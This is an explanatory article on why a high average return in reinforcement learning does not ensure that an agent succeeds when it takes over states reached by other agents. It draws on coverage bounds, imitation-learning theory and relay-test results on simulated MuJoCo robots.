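# Average return and failure on states reached by other agents

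## What does it mean to test an agent on another agent's states?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Researchers usually grade the trained agent by its average return, which is the total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes from the ordinary starting point. In those episodes the agent meets only situations that its own actions have led to. In use, it may have to take over a task that someone else began, as a self-driving system does when a human driver hands over control mid-journey. An agent with a high average return can still fail after such a takeover.

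One example is a simulated humanoid robot with a torso, two arms and two legs. At every time step, the agent sets the torque at 17 joints. According to Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, the reference page for the current version of this common test task, the robot earns 5 points for each step on which it stays up, plus a bonus for forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. The episode ends after 1,000 steps (about 15 seconds of simulated time), or earlier if the torso's height leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. Every episode begins in almost the same upright pose, with random noise of at most 0.01 on each position and velocity.

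Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, to train ten agents on an earlier version of this task, varying only the random seed. The robot fell in 0.62% of episodes from the usual start, but in 38.0% of trials when an agent took over part-way through a successful run by one of the other nine. The researchers noticed that each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over therefore has to shift the moving robot from the other agent's posture to its own without letting it fall.

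### States, policies and returns

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), written $M = (S, A, R, T, p)$. $S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment; for the humanoid, that means the position and velocity of every body part. $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. $R$ gives the reward, and $p$ is the distribution from which each episode's starting state is drawn. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Takeover tests rely on this property, because it lets a tester set the simulator to a state from any run and have a different agent continue from there without needing the earlier history.

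A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the sum of those rewards is the return. Average return is the mean over many episodes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big].$$

A policy also has a state distribution, $d_\pi$, which describes how often it visits each state when it runs from the usual starting points. Average return equals the average episode length times the average reward per step over the states in $d_\pi$, so a state that the policy never visits does not affect its average return.

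### Why a held-out test set does not settle the matter

Supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, has a routine check for this sort of blind spot. The researcher sets some examples aside, trains on the rest and compares the errors on the two sets. Reinforcement learning long lacked this check. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much work on standard benchmarks, including the simulated robots, evaluates a policy in exactly the same environment it was trained in.

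*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is inadequate to test an agent on a withheld part of its own recorded experience, as one would test a supervised model on withheld data. The agent's policy generated that experience, so the test measures how well the agent uses the data it collected and ignores what it never collected. A policy that copes with only a tiny part of the state space could pass. With the humanoid, nearly all the withheld states from late in training would show the robot in the agent's usual posture.

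Ordinary training also doesn't push an agent to learn to act well outside the states it usually visits. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explore-Go* that an agent with a single task already earns the maximum return if it acts optimally in every state the optimal policy visits, so learning to act well in other states would not increase its return.

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare two agents. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, call it the endogenous state problem, and they describe it for language models that act in simulated households. Two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) receive one task. After some steps, one of them is at the wrong cabinet with raw beef, while the other has cooked the beef and put it on the table. The final scores differ, but they do not reveal whether the better checkpoint would have rescued the other one's position.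 Liu and Qian separate the two roles in a formula:

$$J(W, R) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_W}\big[V_R(s)\big].$$

Here $W$ is the agent that acts until the handover, $d_W$ is the distribution of states it hands over, and $V_R(s)$ is the probability that agent $R$ succeeds from state $s$. Ordinary evaluation covers only the cases where $W$ and $R$ are the same agent, while in a takeover test they are different.

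### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues divide an environment's states into three sets by which policies, if any, can reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches, with more than some tiny probability, when it follows its own policy from a normal start. Off-policy states are those it does not reach this way but some other policy would. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from a normal start.

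Their example is a gridworld, a small board of squares. The agent starts on a fixed square and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It can move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The squares along its learned route are on-policy, and those it could have crossed by choosing other moves are off-policy. Because every move goes to the right, it can never reach the upper left corner, the lower left corner or a pocket behind a wall. The upper left corner is still a valid square, and an agent placed there could reach the goal.

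States from another agent's run are reachable because that agent got to them from the same starting distribution under the same rules. They are off-policy for the agent under test only if it does not visit them itself, so Witty and colleagues warn testers to check for overlap. Their 2018 experiments included a test of this kind, called "agent swaps", in which an agent starts midway through another agent's trajectory. For a robot with continuous positions and velocities, no exact state ever recurs, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy states has to be looser and depend on whether the two agents keep to the same regions of the state space.

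Witty and colleagues doubt that success on off-policy states is really generalization. An agent that stores a separate value for every square of the gridworld, and explores long enough, will act well on every reachable square, yet most observers would not say that it generalizes. They consider performance on unreachable states stronger evidence. They also note that an outside evaluator often has no record of training and so cannot know whether the agent met a given off-policy state during it. These doubts matter less for takeovers, because a lookup table that covered every reachable state would be safe to hand control to, whether or not it generalizes. They do limit what a pass can prove, since the agent may have met similar states in training. A failure is easier to interpret, because it shows that the agent cannot cope in a state it could have visited while learning.

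### Controllable states

Some reachable states are hopeless. A humanoid that is already toppling, with its feet off the ground, will fall under any policy, and a test that included such states would count failures that no agent could have avoided. Lan and colleagues therefore test only on what they call controllable states. A state $s$ is controllable if it occurs at some step $t$ of a trajectory that has a high return, with

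$$t \le T - L,$$

where $T$ is the length of the trajectory and $L$ is the number of steps for which the test agent must keep going. The inequality guarantees that the original run continued for at least $L$ steps after $s$ without a failure. In plain words, a controllable state is one from which some policy has in fact succeeded. The other agent's good run is the evidence that success was possible.

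Witty and colleagues needed such evidence when they tested agents on Amidar, a Pac-Man-like Atari game whose board they altered in ways that ordinary play cannot produce. A low score on an altered board could mean that the agent is brittle or that the board offers little reward. To tell these apart, they trained new agents on each type of alteration. These agents earned 94% of the ordinary reward on boards with an added line segment, but only 14% on boards with enemies removed. A poor score on a board without enemies is therefore weak evidence that an agent that has never seen such a board is brittle.

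The definition has three weaknesses. The tester must decide what counts as a high return. Where transitions involve chance, a single good run shows only that success was possible, not that it was likely. And the method misses controllable states that no available agent has passed through, as well as those from which a better policy could recover but no agent yet has.

Stricter certificates exist for simpler environments. In their household tasks, Liu and Qian hand over only at states exactly two actions from success, which they verify by trying every continuation of one or two actions in the simulator. Whether a state qualifies then depends only on the environment, not on the agent that reached it. This enumeration is infeasible for a humanoid with 17 continuous torques and hundreds of steps to go. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser test in BabyAI, a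 grid of rooms where the agent follows written instructions. A pretrained policy first runs 100 times to find out which rooms are reachable, and the fine-tuned policy then starts from 10 random positions in each of those rooms. The pretrained policy's runs determine the rooms but not the exact starting states, so they do not certify each starting position as the stranger's runs do for the humanoid.

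### How this differs from other kinds of generalization

Researchers use "generalization" for several kinds of change between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues sort benchmarks by the part of the MDP that varies: the starting state, the dynamics, the observations or the reward. For the humanoid, the dynamics might change through weaker gravity or heavier limbs, the observations through different colours in the camera image, and the reward through an instruction to walk backwards. After a takeover, only the agent's starting state is new, while the physics, sensors and goal are the same as in training. Lan and colleagues therefore classify their test as a change to the initial state set.

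The survey by Kirk and colleagues covers policies that train on one collection of levels or tasks and then face another. It explicitly leaves out the older question of how policies handle new states within a single MDP, which includes takeovers. So although 42 of the survey's 55 environments vary the starting state, more than vary any other factor, that count doesn't show that takeovers are well studied.

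Whether a situation counts as a new level or a new starting state depends partly on how the problem is formalized. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the agent observes everything that affects rewards and transitions, one can rewrite any collection of levels as a single MDP in which the level only determines the starting state. In Four Rooms, a small maze, the agent sees the doorways and the goal, so a maze with other doorways is formally another starting state. The two cases still differ in reachability, because no sequence of actions moves a doorway, while a sequence of actions did bring the humanoid into the other agent's posture.

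Small perturbations of the observations give the robot slightly wrong readings of a familiar kind of state, whereas after a takeover the readings are correct but the state is unfamiliar. Lan and colleagues included agents trained to withstand perturbed observations, and on the humanoid these also failed after most takeovers. In games with unfamiliar teammates or opponents, the other agent keeps acting throughout the episode, whereas in a takeover it has no further influence once the test agent starts to act.

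### Average return and takeover failure rate

The comparison, then, is between two quantities. One is the average return $J(\pi)$, which an agent earns from its own start. The other is the takeover failure rate,

$$F(\pi) = \Pr_{s \sim C}\big[\pi \text{ fails from } s\big],$$

where $C$ is a collection of controllable states from the trajectories of stranger agents, that is, agents trained independently of the one under test. Failure here means catastrophic failure: the simulator ends the episode because the robot has fallen or, in tasks without such a rule, the return drops below a stated threshold.

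Besides using different states, average return measures mean reward, while the takeover failure rate counts failures in runs that start midway instead of from a standstill. A fair comparison therefore needs a control. The tester restarts an agent from states in its own trajectories and measures how often it fails, which gives the own-state failure rate. For the SAC humanoids this rate was 0.92%, so restarting midway did little harm by itself, and the rise to 38.0% came from using another agent's states.

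An agent's takeover failure rate depends on which other agents supplied the states. The same SAC agents failed from 33.6% of the states supplied by agents trained with TD3, another common algorithm, and from 83.8% of those supplied by agents trained with SA-PPO, a method designed to withstand perturbed observations. Anyone reporting the rate therefore has to say whose runs the states came from.

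## Why does a high average return not guarantee safe takeovers?

The own-state failure rate and the takeover failure rate average the same quantity over different states. Let $f(s)$ be the chance that a policy fails within $L$ steps when it starts from state $s$. Let $d$ be the policy's own state distribution and $v$ the distribution of the controllable states that strangers supply. Then

$$F_{\text{own}} = \sum_s d(s)\,f(s), \qquad F_{\text{takeover}} = \sum_s v(s)\,f(s),$$

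with integrals in place of the sums when states are continuous. A high average return would guarantee safe takeovers if it implied a low $F_{\text{own}}$, and if a low $F_{\text{own}}$ implied a low $F_{\text{takeover}}$. Neither implication holds in general, and the step from an agent's own states to other agents' states can fail completely.

### Changing a policy where it never goes

Suppose a policy $\pi$ has a high average return and never reaches a set of states $N$ from the usual starting points. Let $\pi'$ be a policy that chooses the same actions as $\pi$ outside $N$ and any actions inside it. From the usual starting points, neither policy enters $N$, so both produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. Their average returns and own-state failure rates are therefore equal, but inside $N$, $f$ may be 0 for one policy and 1 for the other.

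For the humanoid, $\pi'$ could set all 17 torques to zero whenever the robot is in a posture the policy never reaches by itself. The robot would run as well as before in the ordinary test but collapse after a takeover. If every stranger state lay in $N$, the takeover failure rate could rise from 0 to 100% without changing the average return. Even if the policy entered $N$ in one episode in a thousand, rewriting it there could change the average return by at most 0.1% of the range of possible returns.

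Nobody would build $\pi'$ on purpose, so one may ask whether ordinary training ever produces anything like it. It does in a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, and the aim is to drive the state to zero. The policy is a matrix $K$, and the state evolves as

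$$x_{h} = (A + BK)\,x_{h-1},$$

where $A$ and $B$ describe the system. Control costs nothing in their version, so $K$ is optimal from a starting state $x_0$ exactly when $(A+BK)x_0 = 0$. This condition constrains $K$ only in the directions that the training starts span. Infinitely many controllers therefore reach the lowest possible training cost, and they differ arbitrarily in every other direction.

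Suppose, for example, that the state is two-dimensional, $A$ and $B$ are both the identity matrix, and training starts only from the state $(1,0)$. Every optimal controller sends that state to zero in one step. From $(0,1)$, one of these controllers also reaches zero in one step, another leaves the state unchanged, and a third doubles it at every step. All three have the same perfect training score. Razin and colleagues prove that in systems of this kind, policy gradient, which adjusts $K$ in small steps that lower the training cost, ends with the controller that does nothing in the untrained direction.

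Witty and colleagues call good performance on on-policy states "repetition" and rank it as the weakest of the generalization capabilities they define. An average return measured from the usual start is evidence only of repetition.

### What coverage would guarantee

A guarantee becomes possible if the policy's own runs pass often enough through the states that strangers visit. Suppose there is a number $C$ such that $v(s) \le C\,d(s)$ for every state, so that strangers visit no state more than $C$ times as often as the policy does. (The letter now stands for a number and no longer for the collection of stranger states, whose distribution is $v$.) Since $f$ is never negative,

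$$F_{\text{takeover}} = \sum_s v(s)\,f(s) \;\le\; C\sum_s d(s)\,f(s) = C\,F_{\text{own}}.$$

If the inequality fails on some stranger states, which together make up a share $u$ of $v$, split the sum in two. The states that satisfy it contribute at most $C\,F_{\text{own}}$. The others contribute at most $u$, because $f$ never exceeds 1. Hence

$$F_{\text{takeover}} \le C\,F_{\text{own}} + u.$$

With an own-state failure rate of 2%, $C = 5$ and $u = 0$, takeovers fail at most 10% of the time. If 30% of stranger states violate the inequality, the limit rises to 40%. Both limits can be reached. Suppose the policy always fails from a set of states that makes up 2% of its own distribution and never fails from the rest. If a stranger spends 10% of its time in that set, takeovers fail 10% of the time, and if the policy also fails from all the uncovered states, the total is 40%. A policy that succeeds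 from the uncovered states will fail much less often than the limit, but its own-state failure rate is no evidence that it will succeed there.

The inequality also bounds coverage when the failure rates are known. The SAC humanoids' failure rate rose from 0.92% on their own states to 38.0% on one another's, so full coverage would require $C$ to be at least 41. With $C = 5$, at least a third of the states reached by other agents must lie outside coverage.

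### Why $C$ is unknown and often infinite

The same constant appears in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it as the smallest upper bound, across all state-action pairs, on the ratio of how often a policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. The constant is at least 1 because both sets of frequencies add up to 1. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a value near 1 means that the data resemble the target policy's own runs. For takeovers, the ratio only has to cover states, because the test agent chooses its own actions after the handover.

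*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nobody can compute this coefficient exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy, so practitioners use estimated density ratios and similar diagnostics. A takeover tester can run both agents, but the runs provide only samples, and $C$ depends on the densities behind them. Suppose a stranger always holds a posture that is absent from 1,000 independently sampled states of the test agent. The test agent's true frequency for that posture could be zero or plausibly as high as 0.3%, so $C$ could be anywhere from about 330 to infinity. With an own-state failure rate of 2%, any value of 50 or more makes the bound useless.

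Large density ratios are normal in continuous spaces. A running robot repeats nearly the same cycle of positions and velocities, so its states lie close to a thin loop in a space of many dimensions. Two agents' loops may not share any points, and where $d$ is zero and $v$ is not, the ratio is infinite. The ratio can still be very large when random noise spreads the states out. If two agents' states follow bell curves of equal width in 40 coordinates, with the centres one standard deviation apart in each, the curves overlap heavily in any single coordinate. Yet the density ratio at a typical stranger state is around $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

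Lan and colleagues checked directly whether different agents visit the same states. They took the two best humanoid agents from each of three algorithms, ran each agent 200 times, sampled 5,000 states and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that projects high-dimensional data onto a plane and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The states of the six agents formed separate clusters with almost no overlap, even for agents trained by the same algorithm. t-SNE distorts distances, so $C$ can't be calculated from the plot, but the separation makes a small value very hard to believe.

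With the pair $(C, u)$, a few extreme states no longer make the bound infinite, as they can with a single maximum. One can lower $C$ by leaving more states outside, which makes $u$ larger. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models, replacing the maximum with a "coverage profile", the whole distribution of the logarithm of the density ratio. According to the paper, the profile cannot be estimated in general because it depends on the unknown density of the data.

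### How a policy can succeed without coverage

A policy may still succeed in states it never visits, because its actions may pull the system back to where it usually runs. Control theorists call the set of starting states from which a controller can do this its region of attraction. A motorized cart that balances a pole might recover from a tilt of ten degrees but not from one of forty, because the motor can't move the cart under the pole in time. Within the region, the deviation usually shrinks quickly. If each step removes a tenth of it, less than 1% remains after 50 steps.

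The region of attraction can be much larger than the set of states the policy visits, as the humanoids also show. Lan and colleagues observed that even the agents they had trained to handle takeovers ran in one kind of posture, and moved the robot into that posture when another agent had left it in a different one. The agents' own state distribution stayed narrow while the set of states they could recover from grew. The added term $u$ in the bound only has to include uncovered states from which the policy can fail. If the policy never fails from two-thirds of the 30% in the worked example, the limit drops from 40% to 20%.

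Average return shows little about the range of states from which an agent can recover. Humanoid episodes all begin in nearly the same pose, so a high return shows only that the agent recovers from tiny disturbances and from those it causes itself. Another agent's running posture may be much further from its usual poses than these disturbances push it.

A policy can also succeed because its network has learned a rule that holds beyond the states it trained on. Razin and colleagues work out when this happens in their linear systems. Each training step improves the controller on every state that the run passes through, including the poorly controlled states early in training. If the system's own motion carries those early runs into new directions, the controller learns to handle them. In one such system, which shifts the state from each axis to the next, a single starting state is enough. The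 trained controller's remaining error in unseen directions, as a fraction of the error of a controller that does nothing there, is at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $H$ the length of an episode. With five dimensions this comes to 64% for episodes of 5 steps and under 3% for episodes of 45.

So the states the agent visits during training matter, as well as those it visits once trained. The proof for randomly generated systems is much weaker, because it covers only the first training step and requires a tiny learning rate. Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest, however, that the pattern extends to non-linear systems and neural networks. Neural networks don't always learn the intended rule. In the 2018 Amidar experiments by Witty and colleagues, the agent earned reward by traversing line segments on a board. When the experimenters marked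 one segment as already filled, the agent was at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

Imitation learning has the same mismatch between training and test states, and researchers have studied it longest there. In behaviour cloning, a learner copies an expert by supervised learning on recorded states and actions. It trains on states the expert reached but has to act in states it reaches itself. A small mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that these errors compound, and bounded the resulting loss in performance by a term that grows with the square of the task's length.

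The usual statement of the theorem comes from a follow-up paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the expert's states. Let the task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If $\mathcal{C}$ denotes expected total cost, the learner $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

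$$\mathcal{C}(\pi) \le \mathcal{C}(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may raise the cost of every remaining step by up to 1. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 40 over 200.

Quadratic growth in cost is the worst case, and it occurs in tasks where a single mistake does lasting damage. Ross and colleagues show that the bound shrinks to $kT\epsilon$ if the expert can recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most $k$, and if $\epsilon$ is the learner's error on the states it reaches itself.

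Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), aims to make that error small. It first trains a policy on the expert's trajectories. Then it runs this policy, records the states it reaches and asks the expert what to do in each of them. It adds the answers to the dataset, retrains on all the data and repeats. The training set comes to include states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, along with the expert's corrections. It still lacks the states a third agent reaches, unless the learner happens to have reached them too.

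Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, connect compounding error to the density ratio, which compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of $TCk\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. For $T = 100$ steps, an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, $C = 5$ and $k = 1$, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10. If the expert never visits some states, the ratio can be infinite, and then only the quadratic bound applies. In one of their examples, a self-driving car learns that the previous action nearly always predicts the current one. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking and ends up in situations that no human driver demonstrated.

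Later work has narrowed the conditions for quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the extra cost can grow only linearly with the horizon. For deterministic experts, this requires that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, that one set of parameters serves all time steps, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. In the paper's tests on a two-legged robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall after the rewards were normalized. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found strong dependence on the horizon in tasks where the learner observes only part of the state. It suggests that the main cause is a learner that cannot represent the expert's behaviour, not a shortage of data.

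When actions are continuous, an imitator's errors can grow faster than quadratically with the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, with or without the expert in control. A smooth, deterministic imitator still makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's states by a factor exponential in the horizon. This happens because the recorded data fit two different systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough destabilizes one of them. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. The problem goes away if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, which is again a form of coverage. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic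 Control?* (2026) also proves that errors can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, a factor of about a million after 20.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning solved the common imitation benchmarks of the time, which they considered too easy to expose the problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot takes before observing its surroundings again. Compounding errors were a significant factor only with the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations. With more data, a bigger factor was that the demonstrators' actions depended on earlier events as well as the present state. Coverage is still part of the standard diagnosis, though. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations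 cover the states the robot will meet.

The theorems don't transfer directly to takeovers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning practises on states it reaches itself, so its average return already includes the consequences of its own mistakes. A takeover puts it in an unfamiliar state all at once, whereas a cloned policy drifts into one as its errors accumulate. In both cases, a low error rate on one distribution of states limits the error rate on another only if the ratio between the two distributions is bounded.

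### How an average hides rare failures

Even on an agent's own states, average return is a poor measure of failure. Suppose an agent falls in a fraction $q$ of episodes and earns a return of $R$ in the rest. If every fall came at the first step and wiped out the whole return, the mean would be $(1-q)R$. A 1% failure rate therefore lowers the mean return by at most 1%, and by about half as much if the falls come halfway through on average. A self-driving car that crashes in the last minute of an hour's journey still earns nearly all its reward, unless the designer has added a penalty for crashing.

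Differences between training runs easily exceed a loss of that size. Lan and colleagues report an average return of 5,650 ± 238 for their SAC humanoids, where 238 is presumably the standard deviation across the ten training seeds. One per cent of the return is 57 points, about a quarter of that spread, so the failure rate would have to rise by about four percentage points for the lost return to match it. Failures are even easier to miss in small evaluations, since an agent that fails in 1% of episodes has a 90% chance of completing ten episodes without a failure.

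An agent with a higher average return can also fail more often. Lan and colleagues also trained SAC agents that began many of their training episodes from other agents' states. On the humanoid, these agents averaged 5,695, slightly more than plain SAC, but they fell in 2.65% of episodes from the ordinary start, compared with 0.62% for plain SAC. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, plain SAC had the higher average, 3,662 against 3,609, but it failed in 5.75% of ordinary episodes, compared with 0.34% for the other agents. Both differences in return are smaller than the reported spread, so someone comparing only the averages would have judged the agents equal in both cases.

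## How often do well-trained control agents fail after a takeover?

In theory, an agent with a near-perfect average return could survive every takeover or none, so only experiments can show how often trained agents fail. The main evidence is the relay evaluation that Lan and colleagues published in 2023. They trained 160 agents on four simulated robots and had each agent continue runs that others began. On three of the robots, agents failed after 20% to 82% of takeovers from agents trained with the same algorithm.

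### The relay procedure

The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. They are Humanoid, the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant, and Walker2d, a pair of legs that can move only in a vertical plane. The simulator ends an episode when the robot's height leaves a permitted range or, for every robot except Humanoid, when its body tilts too far. Lan and colleagues left out HalfCheetah, another standard robot, because its episodes continue after a fall, so it has no standard definition of failure.

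Ten agents were trained on each robot with each of four algorithms. Three were SAC, TD3 and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). The fourth was SA-PPO on Humanoid and ATLA-PPO, a related variant of PPO, on the other robots. SAC and TD3 agents trained for three million steps but PPO agents for only one million, so differences between them may partly reflect the amount of training.

Every agent takes its turn as test agent and as stranger. For each pair, the test runs as follows:

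1. The stranger runs 200 episodes from the usual start.
2. The tester keeps the 100 runs with the highest returns.
3. From each of these runs, the tester draws five states, all at least 500 steps before the end of the run.
4. The tester sets the simulator to one of the 500 states and lets the test agent act from there.
5. The test agent passes if it keeps going for $L = 500$ steps, and fails if the simulator ends the episode sooner.

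When both agents come from the same algorithm, each of the ten test agents takes over from the other nine, which gives 90 pairs and 45,000 trials. With that many trials, the random choice of states adds little uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten agents per algorithm.

A full run lasts 1,000 steps, so every takeover happens in its first half. If the draws are spread evenly, about a tenth of the states come from the first 50 steps, when the robot is still setting off from a starting pose that all agents share. Taking over from these states should be easy, so the failure rate for a robot at full speed may be somewhat higher than the reported average. The test agent also takes over all the torques from one step to the next, with no period in which it shares control with the stranger or the robot slows down.

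### Failure rates on the four robots

The table gives the average failure rates in percent. The third column is the control, in which the strangers restart from their own states.

| Robot | Stranger's algorithm | Strangers on their own states | SAC test agents | TD3 test agents | PPO test agents | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO test agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.92 | 38.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 65.1 |
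| Humanoid | TD3 | 0.62 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 78.4 | 67.5 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.91 | 48.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 63.2 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 0.12 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 92.9 | 77.0 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 0.78 | 26.9 | 35.9 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 0.31 | 22.7 | 36.9 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.00 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Walker2d | ATLA-PPO | 0.64 | 19.9 | 29.4 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.37 | 32.6 | 44.1 | 62.1 | 40.8 |
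| Hopper | TD3 | 0.53 | 31.9 | 19.8 | 70.2 | 43.8 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.85 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 56.5 | 36.8 |
| Hopper | ATLA-PPO | 0.01 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| Ant | SAC | 0.63 | 2.70 | 8.98 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| Ant | TD3 | 1.11 | 2.90 | 10.0 | 3.98 | 4.25 |
| Ant | PPO | 1.03 | 2.62 | 9.95 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| Ant | ATLA-PPO | 1.26 | 2.32 | 7.58 | 3.13 | 3.76 |

On Humanoid, PPO agents failed from 81.6% of the states reached by other PPO agents, while the agents that reached those states failed from only 3.91% of them. On Walker2d, PPO agents never failed from their own states but failed from 70.1% of one another's. Ant is the exception because its four legs make it hard to tip over, but even Ant agents failed at least three times as often from the states of others trained with the same algorithm as from their own.

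Agents do not reliably fail less often when they take over from agents trained with the same algorithm. On Humanoid, SAC agents failed from 38.0% of the states reached by other SAC agents and 33.6% of those reached by TD3 agents. On Walker2d, SAC agents failed from 26.9% of SAC states and 14.5% of PPO states. On Hopper, however, TD3 agents failed least often when they took over from other TD3 agents.

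In their abstract, Lan and colleagues describe the 3.9% for PPO on Humanoid as the failure rate in regular testing, but in their results table they define it as the rate at which the strangers fail when restarted from their own controllable states, which is an own-state failure rate. A regular test starts every episode at the beginning and includes the bad runs, whereas the own-state test lasts 500 steps and uses only states from the better half of the runs.

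The failure rate from the usual start can differ a lot from the rate from the agents' own states. For SAC agents, Lan and colleagues report rates of 0.62% and 0.92% respectively on Humanoid, but 5.75% and 0.37% on Hopper. The gap on Hopper is probably because discarding the worse half of the runs removed most of those that ended in a fall. Lan and colleagues give no failure rate from the usual start for the PPO humanoids, so their results don't show whether 3.9% is higher or lower than the rate in a regular test. It is still the right control for the 81.6%, because both figures come from the same states.

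Most of the own-state failure rates are above zero, even though every test state was supposed to precede at least 500 safe steps in the original run. Something must therefore have differed on the second attempt, perhaps randomness in the agents' actions. This difference accounts for at most four percentage points of failure on any robot.

Failure rates vary widely between pairs of agents. Lan and colleagues report a failure rate of 38.0 ± 33.9% for SAC on Humanoid. The 33.9 is presumably the standard deviation between pairs, since single pass-or-fail trials with this average would have a standard deviation of 48.5. With a spread this wide, some pairs rarely failed while others failed most of the time. A tester who tried only one pair could happen to pick one that rarely fails and conclude that a SAC humanoid takes over safely. PPO agents have a higher average, 81.6, and a smaller spread,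 19.1, so few of those pairs can have worked well.

An agent that survived a takeover usually earned points at about the normal rate. SAC humanoids that successfully took over from other SAC agents earned 2,733 points in 500 steps, while the agents they replaced had earned 2,743 from the same states. When the new agents failed, they earned 319 points on average. At a SAC agent's usual rate of about 5.6 points per step, earning that many takes less than 60 steps, or under a second of simulated time.

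### How much the test's own settings matter

A takeover failure rate depends on how long the test agent has to survive and on what counts as failure. Lan and colleagues varied both for SAC agents on Humanoid, and the table gives the failure rates in percent. In its last three columns, the simulator keeps running after a fall, and a trial counts as a failure if the return over 500 steps is below the threshold. A normal run has a return above 2,800.

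| Stranger's algorithm | Fall within 50 steps | Within 100 | Within 200 | Within 500 | Return below 500 | Below 1,000 | Below 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1 | 30.7 | 32.3 | 38.0 | 30.6 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| TD3 | 11.2 | 21.7 | 24.0 | 33.6 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 28.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 45.3 |
| SA-PPO | 73.8 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

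Most failures come soon after the switch. On SAC states, the failure rate is 21.1% after 50 steps and 30.7% after 100 steps (about a second and a half). Extending the test from 100 to 200 steps adds less than three percentage points for any group of stranger agents.

The apparent rise between 200 and 500 steps is less certain. The spread on SAC states drops from ±33.9 in the 500-step column to about ±11 in the 200-step column. Lan and colleagues do not explain this, and the two columns may come from different calculations. The returns are also hard to reconcile with the rise. SAC humanoids that failed from TD3 states scored 388 points on average. If the two columns were comparable, nearly 30% of these failures would have come after step 200, by which time a running robot has about 1,100 points. The earlier failures would then have averaged only about 100 points, or fewer than 20 steps, although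 more than half of those robots were still up after 50 steps. The safer estimates are therefore the 200-step rates, which are 32.3% on SAC states and 24.0% on TD3 states.

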